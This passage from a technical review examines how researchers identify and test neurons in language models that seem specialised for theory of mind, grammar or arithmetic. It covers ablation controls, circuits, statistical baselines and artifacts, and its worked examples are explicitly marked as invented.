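AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Their localizer compared 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs or records. With so few stories, a unit needs a t-value of only about 2.6 to reach the top 1% by chance, so many of the selected units may have been unrelated to beliefs.

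They tested the models on ToMi, a set of stories in which someone moves an object. In a false-belief question, one character was away during the move and still thinks the object is in its old place. In a true-belief question, the character saw the move. The table shows the accuracy of three models with 1% of units ablated.

| Model | Question | No ablation | Theory-of-mind units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
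| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | False belief | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | True belief | 75.3% | 75.3% | 68.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | False belief | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | True belief | 86.4% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | False belief | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | True belief | 59.4% | 56.6% | 60.1% |

The LLaMA result is what specialised units would produce, since accuracy fell only on false-belief questions. Phi's accuracy on false-belief questions collapsed, but it collapsed equally when random units were ablated, which shows why the random control is necessary. Phi also got better at true-belief questions, which suggests that the damaged model simply named the object's current location more often. In Qwen, ablating random units did far more harm than ablating the selected ones.

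Jamaa and colleagues extended the tests to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared zeroing the top 1% of units in each ranking with zeroing the bottom 1% and with zeroing random units, drawn 15 times per model. Zeroing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on either the mathematical benchmarks or the three theory-of-mind benchmarks. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered accuracy more than zeroing those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

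On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the bottom units did more damage than ablating the top ones. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active, but they selected the units with the lowest t-values. In the arithmetic search, these are units with higher values on easy problems than on hard ones. They are not inactive, and there is no reason to expect a model to do mathematics without them.

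Prompt length could also have put critical units in the bottom set, because the arithmetic localizer averages over all tokens. One of its hard problems is "Solve 151 + 192?", with the answer 343, and one of its easy problems is "Solve 7 + 15?", with the answer 22. If every digit is a token, the hard prompt has 16 tokens and the easy one 12, counting "Question", "Answer" and the punctuation but not spaces or line breaks. Suppose 100 prompts of each kind had these lengths, and the model had LLaMA2-7B's first-token spikes.

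| Value at the first token | Mean on hard problems | Mean on easy problems | Welch t | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,556.8 | 159.8 | 213.1 | −36 | Bottom |
| −1,507.0 | −94.2 | −125.6 | 36 | Top |

The largest spike would fall in the bottom set and the second-largest in the top set. Zeroing either set could then hurt the model's performance on any task, including questions about beliefs. This explanation is untested. It can't apply to the Llama 3.1 models in the study, because they use one token for each of these numbers, so both kinds of problem have the same length.

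Jamaa and colleagues' scoring method may also have made general damage more visible. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so even a badly damaged model chose one of them. Jamaa and colleagues required the model to generate the letter of the right answer, so a model that could no longer follow this format would fail even if it could still do the mathematics.

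### Larger localizers and related units

*On Emergent Social World Models* addresses the small number of stories by using GPT-5 to write 100 new items for each condition of four localizers, which cover false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgement. Two of the localizers pair each target item with a matched control. Using this larger set, the paper reports causal evidence for theory-of-mind units and suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms for pragmatic reasoning, such as working out what a speaker implies. If so, "theory-of-mind unit" would be too narrow a label for some of the units.

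Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested how broad a label should be by measuring how much the units found in different searches overlapped. They compared units for three kinds of grammatical agreement: between subject and verb ("the dogs bark"), between determiner and noun ("these dogs"), and between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. Units for one kind of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for the other kinds, but by only 6% to 8% with units for unrelated grammar. The higher overlap supports a label such as "agreement" for the shared units.

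The evidence that these units respond to grammar rather than to unusual wording is weaker. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar correct. The units selected with these sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement. The researchers also say they need further interventions to establish how much the shared units matter for agreement.

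### Circuits for language and arithmetic

Hanna and colleagues propose circuits as an alternative to localizers. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs that is enough to perform a task. To test one, they run the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet" and replace everything outside the circuit with its values on "The key on the cabinet". This is resample ablation applied to nearly the whole model. They measure the circuit's faithfulness as

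F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the full model's score, for example the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, m_C is the score with only the circuit intact, and m_0 is the score on the altered prompt. If the full model scores 0.8, the altered prompt gives −0.6 and the circuit gives 0.6, F is 1.2/1.4, or 0.86. They kept the smallest circuit with an F of at least 0.85.

They did this for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks test the form of language, such as agreement and plural endings, and five test its use, such as recalling capitals or comparing years. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number found in at least one of the two. The median was 0.15 for pairs of form tasks and 0.11 for both pairs of use tasks and mixed pairs. Form tasks overlap only slightly more with one another than with use tasks, so the circuits do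 not form a single language network.

Hanna and colleagues got a different result with a second measure, in which they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind (form or use) than on tasks of the other kind. This gives some support to a division between language and other abilities, even though Hanna and colleagues reject the evidence for a network of language units.

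*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) applied the same approach to arithmetic in five models and controlled the wording of the prompts more closely.

| Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate, in numerals | The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is | 5 |
| Calculate, in words | The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five |
| Spell out, without calculating | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is | two times one plus three |
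| Choose the right verb form | The keys on the cabinet | are |

Models used similar circuits to calculate in numerals and in words, although the prompts share few tokens. When asked to spell out an expression instead of calculating it, they used a different circuit, even though both prompts contain the same expression. Digit tokens alone could not produce this pattern. Kisako and colleagues conclude that models process language and arithmetic with largely separate circuits. They found this even for similar tasks, such as working out which words in a sentence belong together and which part of an expression to calculate first.

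Neither circuit study can confirm a label for a single unit, because the smallest parts they separate are whole attention heads and whole MLPs. A circuit for addition could include an MLP in which only a few neurons are involved in addition.

### What a double dissociation requires

Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation when damage to one part of the brain impairs task A more than task B, and damage to another part impairs B more than A. In an invented example, a researcher resamples two sets of units in a model and measures its accuracy on sums and on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

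| Units resampled | Grammar | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Grammar units | 70% | 89% |
| Addition units | 89% | 60% |
| Matched controls for either set | 89% | 89% |

Ablating the addition units alone would show only a single dissociation. A sum has hundreds of possible wrong answers and a grammar question has one, so any general disturbance might affect sums first. But ablating the grammar units has the opposite effect, so a general disturbance can't fully explain the results.

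Guessing scores 50% on the grammar questions and almost nothing on the sums. Measured above those baselines, the drop from 90% to 70% on grammar is a loss of half, while the drop from 90% to 60% on sums is a loss of a third. Scores on both tasks must also start well above chance, so that they have room to fall. In the tests by AlKhamissi and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 28% on four-choice mathematics questions before any ablation, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly show whether the model had lost mathematical ability.

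Other parts of the design matter as much as the pattern in the table. The researcher should select units with one group of prompts and test them with another. She should ablate the same number of units in each set, replace their activations with values they take naturally, and draw matched controls from the same layers. She should also vary how each task is written, since otherwise one set might be specialised for digits and the other for words.

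The evidence for a language network does not meet this standard. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails every task posed in words because it cannot understand the instructions. Prompts such as "36 + 47 =" would partly avoid this problem because they contain no sentence. If a model could still complete them after losing its grammar, and ablating a different set of units impaired arithmetic but spared grammar, that would be good evidence that the two sets have different functions.

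The theory-of-mind units that Jamaa and colleagues tested fail the test for double dissociation more clearly. To pass, they would have to matter more than the arithmetic units for questions about beliefs, but they mattered less on all three benchmarks.

Even a successful double dissociation would be evidence about each set of units as a whole, not about every unit in it. If 30 of the 1,310 selected units caused the whole effect, the table would look the same, but the label would be unsupported for the other 1,280.

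## A sequence of tests for a candidate unit

Suppose the researcher's search over 100 sums and 100 capital prompts returns one MLP neuron that stands out. Its activation at the last token averages 4.0 on the sums and 0.1 on the capitals, with an AUROC of 0.99. The neuron and all its measurements are invented, but its model has as many MLP neurons as LLaMA2-7B (352,256). The tests start with a few plots and end with a repeat of the whole search in another model and an intervention.

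Before each test, the researcher should write down what the label predicts. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that studies of single neurons relied too much on intuition, and asked researchers to turn their intuitions into falsifiable hypotheses. "This neuron responds to adding" is such a hypothesis, because it predicts a stronger response to "thirty-six plus forty-seven" than to "119 − 36".

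### Plots of the neuron's values

She first records the neuron on its original prompts and on a million tokens of ordinary text, leaving out start-of-text tokens in the ordinary text.

| Plot | Invented result | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of values | Median 0.02, standard deviation 0.4, typical of the layer | The neuron is large on every input |
| Firing rate (values above 1) | 4,000 tokens (0.4%), in 1,100 texts | It is dead, rarely fires or is always on |
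| Value at each token of the sums | 0.1 on the first token, 4.0 on "=" | It spikes on the first token |
| Firing rate on each kind of token | 1,500 of 12,000 equals signs | It detects "=" |
| Firing rate at each position | 0.3% to 0.5% everywhere | It responds mainly to position |

A unit's firing rate alone can discredit its label. In Ait Hou and Hwa's example, a GPT-2 feature (a direction, not a single neuron) fires on 47.5% of their inputs, though its automatic label refers to words that intensify descriptions of sound or scale.

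The plots don't rule out that the neuron detects a plus sign followed by an equals sign, rather than addition. Of its 1,500 firings on "=", 1,200 come after a "+" on the same line, and ordinary text seldom has that sequence without a sum. The position plot also averages over all kinds of text, so it could fail to show that a neuron responds to sums only near the start.

### Luck in the search

The search selected the highest-scoring of 352,256 neurons, so that neuron's score may be partly due to chance. With 10 prompts in each set, a neuron whose activation is unrelated to the contrast has a 1 in 184,756 chance of a perfect AUROC, so about two neurons in this model would get a perfect score by chance. With 100 prompts in each set, the highest AUROC reached by chance would typically be only about 0.69.

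Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured this inflation for attention heads. Robbani compared how 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B arrange demographic groups with how differently those groups answer real surveys. For groups defined by age and political party, the best head correlated with the survey data at 0.74. When the head was chosen on one part of the data and scored on another, the correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

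The researcher therefore scores her neuron on 100 new sums and 100 new capital prompts, and gets an AUROC of 0.98. This rules out luck in the choice of numbers and countries, but not an effect of the two templates. Robbani chose heads on three prompt templates and scored them on a fourth, which is a harder test. *Truth Neurons* (2025) also selects neurons on one set of data and computes their statistics on another, and calls using the same data for both "double-dipping".

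A written label also needs to be tested on new examples. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used only the description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. For neurons in two ordinary transformers, the predictions were right 56.5% and 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Shuffled labels and many comparisons

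To learn how high a score can get by chance in her own data, the researcher can reuse her recordings.

1. Assign the labels "sum" and "capital" to the 200 prompts at random, 100 each.
2. Calculate every neuron's AUROC and write down the highest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Take the value that only 5% of the highest scores exceed.

In the invented search, that value is 0.70, so chance does not explain a neuron with 0.99. The threshold accounts for all 352,256 comparisons. It also allows for near-duplicate neurons, because each shuffle leaves the relations between neurons intact. Robbani used the same method and found that the best of 1,024 heads needed a correlation above 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the kind of group, to beat chance.

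A researcher who instead tests each neuron separately has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides 5% by the number of neurons, 352,256, so each neuron needs a p-value below about 1 in 7 million. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/352,256, and accepts the first k neurons. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted neurons are false discoveries.

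A neuron can pass such a correction without being unusual. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rated planning problems on two kinds of difficulty and correlated the ratings with 5,120 units in one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B. After correction, 2,629 units correlated with one kind and 2,343 with the other.

They then took the top 50 units for each kind. These units predicted the ratings with less error than the whole layer did (0.79 against 1.98 for one kind, and 2.53 against 3.65 for the other). But they did not document that they had left the problems used for scoring out of the selection. When Huang and colleagues repeated the selection within each training portion of the data, the whole layer predicted both ratings better than the selected units did. The two lists of 50 had no units in common, but the selection rule guaranteed this, so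 it is not evidence of two separate abilities.

Shuffling must preserve the correlations between neighbouring data points. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding selective neurons in recordings from mice, estimates false discoveries in three ways. It shifts the record of an animal's behaviour by 25% to 75% of the session, pairs one mouse's neurons with another mouse's behaviour, and simulates neurons without selectivity. A shift breaks the link between neurons and behaviour but keeps the slow changes in each. A search over running text could shift its labels in the same way. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, so shuffling their labels one by one would underestimate chance scores.

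### Prompts that cross five factors

A high score on new prompts still comes from comparing questions about sums with questions about capitals, which differ in many ways. The researcher next writes prompts that vary five factors independently: the operation, whether the prompt names a country, the written form, the length of the question and the position of its last token.

| Operation | Country | Form | Prompt |
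|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Named | Symbols | Medals for Peru: 36 + 47 = |
| Subtracting | Named | Symbols | Medals for Peru: 119 − 36 = |
| Adding | Not named | Words | Medals for the team: thirty-six plus forty-seven equals |
| Subtracting | Not named | Words | Medals for the team: one hundred and nineteen minus thirty-six equals |

All four answers are 83. She adds neutral details, such as "in the last two tournaments", until each question has 20 or 30 tokens. Then she puts unrelated text on the lines above each question, so that the question ends at token 40 or 60.

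| Length of question | Text above it, to end at token 40 | Text above it, to end at token 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
| 30 tokens | 10 tokens | 30 tokens |

Five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations. With the same 20 answers in every combination, she has 640 prompts. She fits the regression

y = β₀ + β_O O + β_E E + β_F F + β_L L + β_P P + β_OF (O × F) + ε

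where y is the neuron's value at the last token, and O, E, F, L and P stand for operation, entity, form, length and position. Each is +½ at one level and −½ at the other. Because the design is balanced, β_O is simply the average on additions minus the average on subtractions, and the other single-factor coefficients work the same way. The coefficient β_OF is the effect of adding in symbols minus its effect in words. The last term, ε, is whatever the factors do not explain, here with a standard deviation of 1.2.

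| Term | Invented coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, not subtracting | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| Country named | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Symbols, not words | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Longer question | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| Later position | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Adding × symbols | 1.8 | 0.19 |

The neuron does not respond to countries or to question length. Position has about a seventh of the effect that adding has. The last row matters most. Adding raises the neuron's value by 3.0 when the question is written in symbols, but by only 1.2 when it is written in words. A neuron that detected only the "+" sign would show no effect in words, so the sign cannot fully explain the response.

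Without the last term, the table would have shown a single effect of 2.1, which is wrong for both forms. Ait Hou and Hwa ran the same kind of check when comparing shared words with shared meanings. The interaction was below 0.04 in every model, so the two effects could be added in their data.

The standard errors above assume that the 640 prompts are independent, but the prompts share only 20 answers. A safer test calculates one difference between adding and subtracting for each answer, then flips the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination. If all 20 are positive, the p-value is 2 in 1,048,576. The researcher does not need to correct this p-value for 352,256 comparisons, because she chose the neuron before she wrote the new prompts. Robbani had 240 items for each kind of group in the causal experiments, but they came from 12 pairs of groups, so the study flipped the signs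 of 12 clusters.

### Factors that no regression can separate

The same regression could not have separated the five factors on the original prompts. Every sum there combines adding, symbols, a short question, an early ending and no country, and every capital prompt has the opposite of all five. The data therefore determine only the total difference of 3.9, and attributing all of it to adding fits as well as attributing all of it to symbols. Some software drops four of the factors without warning. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would give each factor about 0.78, and the researcher could mistake this even split for evidence that the factors contribute equally.

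Partial overlap between factors makes their estimated effects less certain. If two factors have a correlation of r and are unrelated to the others, their standard errors grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is 3.2 for r = 0.95. If the researcher had let number words make her questions longer, the standard error for length could have risen from 0.09 to 0.30, and a real effect of 0.3 would have been easy to miss.

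Arithmetic also prevents some factors from varying independently. The position of the last token equals the length of the question plus the length of the text above it, so the regression can include any two of these but not all three. With positive numbers, an addition and a subtraction that share an answer cannot also share both operands. The researcher matched the answers, so her neuron might respond to the larger first number in the subtractions.

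Calendar questions avoid this problem. Six months after August and six months before August are both February, so the two questions have the same operands and answer and differ in only one word. In the invented data, the neuron's activation is 0.9 higher on questions with "after" than on those with "before". It is also 1.1 higher on "The sum of 36 and 47 is" than on "The difference between 119 and 36 is". A neuron that detected only "+" and "plus" could not produce either result.

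### The cost of controlling for "+"

The researcher might try to remove the influence of the plus sign by adding a column for it to the regression. In her prompts, "+" appears exactly when the operation is adding and the form is symbols, so this column can only replace the interaction term. The coefficient for adding then falls from 2.1 to 1.2, and the coefficient for "+" is 1.8, although the data have not changed.

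Treating 1.2 as the true effect of adding would over-correct, because a plus sign is one of the things that make a model add. If the model computes sums more reliably when the prompt contains "+", a neuron that takes part in adding will be more active on those prompts, and the control removes that activity along with any response to the sign itself. If all her prompts had been in symbols, the control would have left no addition effect to measure. From these prompts, she can conclude only that the part of the effect due to adding in symbol prompts is probably between 1.2 and 3.0.

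To narrow the range, she needs expressions where the plus sign does not mean addition. In Python, (36) + (47) gives 83, but "36" + "47" joins two pieces of text and gives 3647. The neuron averages 4.0 on the first kind of expression, 1.9 on the second and 1.0 on subtractions. So of the 3.0 difference between additions and subtractions, 2.1 depends on adding the numbers and at most about 0.9 on the sign. The sign's share could be smaller, because the model may partly compute 83 even when it should join the text.

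Other controls have the same drawback. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which searches for language-specific features, repeats its comparison with the same meaning expressed in plain text, bullet points and JSON. It flags features whose response varies a lot between formats, and can exclude them before selection. A strict cut-off might discard the addition neuron, whose effect is 3.0 in one form and 1.2 in another.

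Robbani controlled for the similarity between the groups' names. For groups defined by education and income, one head's correlation with the survey data fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.35. Some of the lost correlation may have been genuine, since neighbouring income brackets have similar names because the brackets themselves are close.

Ait Hou and Hwa tried to isolate word form by subtracting a synonym's average activations from the word's. Removing 20 of the resulting directions shrank the excess similarity between different senses of one word by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so these directions may contain some meaning too. Ait Hou and Hwa also accept that neurons that ignore a word's sense may represent the word before the model has resolved its meaning. Such a neuron has a function, even though it is a bad candidate for a concept label.

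Correcting for many comparisons can also exclude neurons with a real effect. The neuron described earlier that helps with sums ending in 3 or 4 has an AUROC of 0.6, below the threshold of 0.70. The researcher would need about 440 prompts in each set to lower the threshold to 0.6.

### The same search in an untrained model

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because several standard methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result. A search for selective neurons should therefore include a model with random weights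 for comparison.

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) included this control in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, which introduced a language model trained mainly on Tamil. They recorded every MLP neuron on 3,000 passages in Tamil script, 1,000 in Tamil written with Latin letters and 2,000 in English. They counted a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from the Tamil-script passages.

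| Model | Selective for Tamil script | Selective for English |
|---|---|---|
| Agaram 2.5B | 44% | 7% |
| Gemma 4, three trained models | 14% in each | 23% to 29% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, random weights | 2.5% | 0.05% |

In the random model, 8,352 of the 337,920 active neurons (2.5%) were Tamil-selective. Most of them probably reflect the mix of texts. Tamil script made up 54% of the tokens for Gemma, and if a neuron's 20 strongest activations were independent random draws from those tokens, 16 or more would be Tamil 1.5% of the time. The remaining percentage point shows that even neurons with random weights respond differently to different tokens.

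The trained Gemma models are well above this baseline, so most of their Tamil-selective neurons are selective because of training, though the baseline does not identify which ones. Kumaresan and colleagues did not report this measurement for a random version of Agaram, but its tokenizer gives Tamil script only 45% of the tokens. At that share, random draws would yield about 0.15%. All the results come from single runs.

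The researchers also did not report neurons that responded to both ways of writing Tamil, because these were no more common in the trained models than in the control with random weights.

They tested written labels in a similar way. Language models examined each neuron's strongest contexts without being told which model it came from, and identified one clear function for 30% of the sampled neurons in Agaram and 45% to 46% in Gemma. The labelling models found no clear function for any of 96 fake neurons made by mixing contexts from different neurons. Agaram had a far larger share of neurons selective for Tamil script than Gemma but a smaller share with a clear function, although the labelling models' weaker Tamil may have contributed to the smaller share.

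To test her own candidate, the researcher repeats the search in a copy of the model with random weights. On the original contrast, 12,000 untrained neurons match the candidate's AUROC of 0.99. They can do this because every sum ends in "=" and every capital prompt in "is", and those tokens have different vectors before any training. On the crossed prompts, 40 untrained neurons match the candidate's effects in both symbols and words, when effects are measured relative to each neuron's own spread. A random neuron can, by chance, respond more strongly to "+" than to "−" and also to "plus" than to "minus". None of the 40 also passes on both "sum" and the calendar questions.

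Comparison with an untrained copy cannot reveal artifacts that arise in training, such as massive activations and outlier dimensions. A unit can therefore exceed this baseline and still be one of these artifacts.

### Probes, rankings and use

Researchers often evaluate a group of units by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the units' values. High accuracy is weak evidence that they chose the right units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared several ways of choosing up to eight neurons and found that ranking by mean difference did about as well as far more sophisticated methods. Even random neurons carried substantial information about the property. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects false statements from MLP neurons, found that its selected neurons clearly beat random ones only when the sets were very small, and that a few hundred random neurons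 recovered much of the same signal.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two errors in this kind of evaluation. The first is to attribute a result to the ranking of units when it comes from the quality of the probe. They ranked the 768 dimensions of a multilingual version of BERT by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They then tested two kinds of probe on the top units from three rankings, from the same rankings reversed, and from a random order.

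In about half of the combinations, as expected, every proper ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse. In the rest, one probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the other probe with its best ranking. One reason was that the usually more accurate probe, which assumes normally distributed values, tended to memorise words. A researcher who compared two rankings using a different probe for each could therefore prefer the worse ranking.

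The second error is to treat information that a probe can read as information the model uses. To test use, Antverg and Belinkov moved each selected unit toward its average for another value of the property,

hᵢ → hᵢ + αᵢ (qᵢ(new) − qᵢ(old))

where qᵢ is the unit's average for words with the old or new value, and αᵢ falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest. They counted how often the model then produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". For Spanish gender, shifting 50 units in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 units to zero made only 1% wrong. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the units hardly mattered.

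Shifting the units ranked highest by mean difference usually changed the most words in the intended way, although that ranking usually did worse than the other two when judged with probes. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same. But the comparison favoured the ranking by mean difference, because each shift is proportional to the difference in means, and this ranking picks the units where that difference is largest. Shifts of up to eight times the natural difference can also push units far outside their usual range. The experiment is better evidence that these units can change a word's gender than that the model normally relies on them to choose it.

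The researcher's last test therefore uses natural values. In each symbolic sum, she replaces the neuron's value with its value on the matched subtraction. The model's average probability for the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The same replacement in control neurons whose values have a similar size and spread leaves it at 0.90. The neuron contributes a little to the answers, but the model can mostly add without it.

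### The cheapest test for each artifact

| Artifact | Visible sign | Cheapest test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | Far from zero on most tokens | Standardise on generic text | Outliers that follow how common the next word is |
| Massive activation | One huge value, often on the first token or punctuation | Plot by token and rescore without the spike | Later tokens' attention to the spike |
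| Attention sink | Several units change when one head leaves the sink | Give both sets the same layout and worked examples | Heads that respond to a token in only one set |
| Dead neuron | No firings in a large sample | Report percentages with and without silent neurons | Neurons whose trigger is absent from the sample |
| Rarely firing neuron | A perfect score from a few firings | Count the prompts in which it fires | Real specialists that need more examples |
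| Always-on neuron | Fires on most tokens of any text | Compare firing rates inside and outside the labelled class | Values that differ in size but not in firing rate |
| Token detector | Fires on nearly every use of one word | Use synonyms or a translation | Detectors for several words with one meaning |
| Phrase detector | Fires on a word only after certain others | Separate the words of the phrase | Detectors for several phrases |
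| Number tokenisation | Response follows the number of digits | Write the numbers as words | Neurons that help to output any number |
| Positional neuron | Same pattern by position in unrelated texts | Add prefixes of several lengths | Neurons that follow the place within a line or template |
| Lucky selection | Score drops on new prompts | Shuffle the labels | Any real difference between the sets other than the one named |
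| Effect of random weights | Equally good neurons in an untrained copy | Repeat the search in that copy | Artifacts that training creates |
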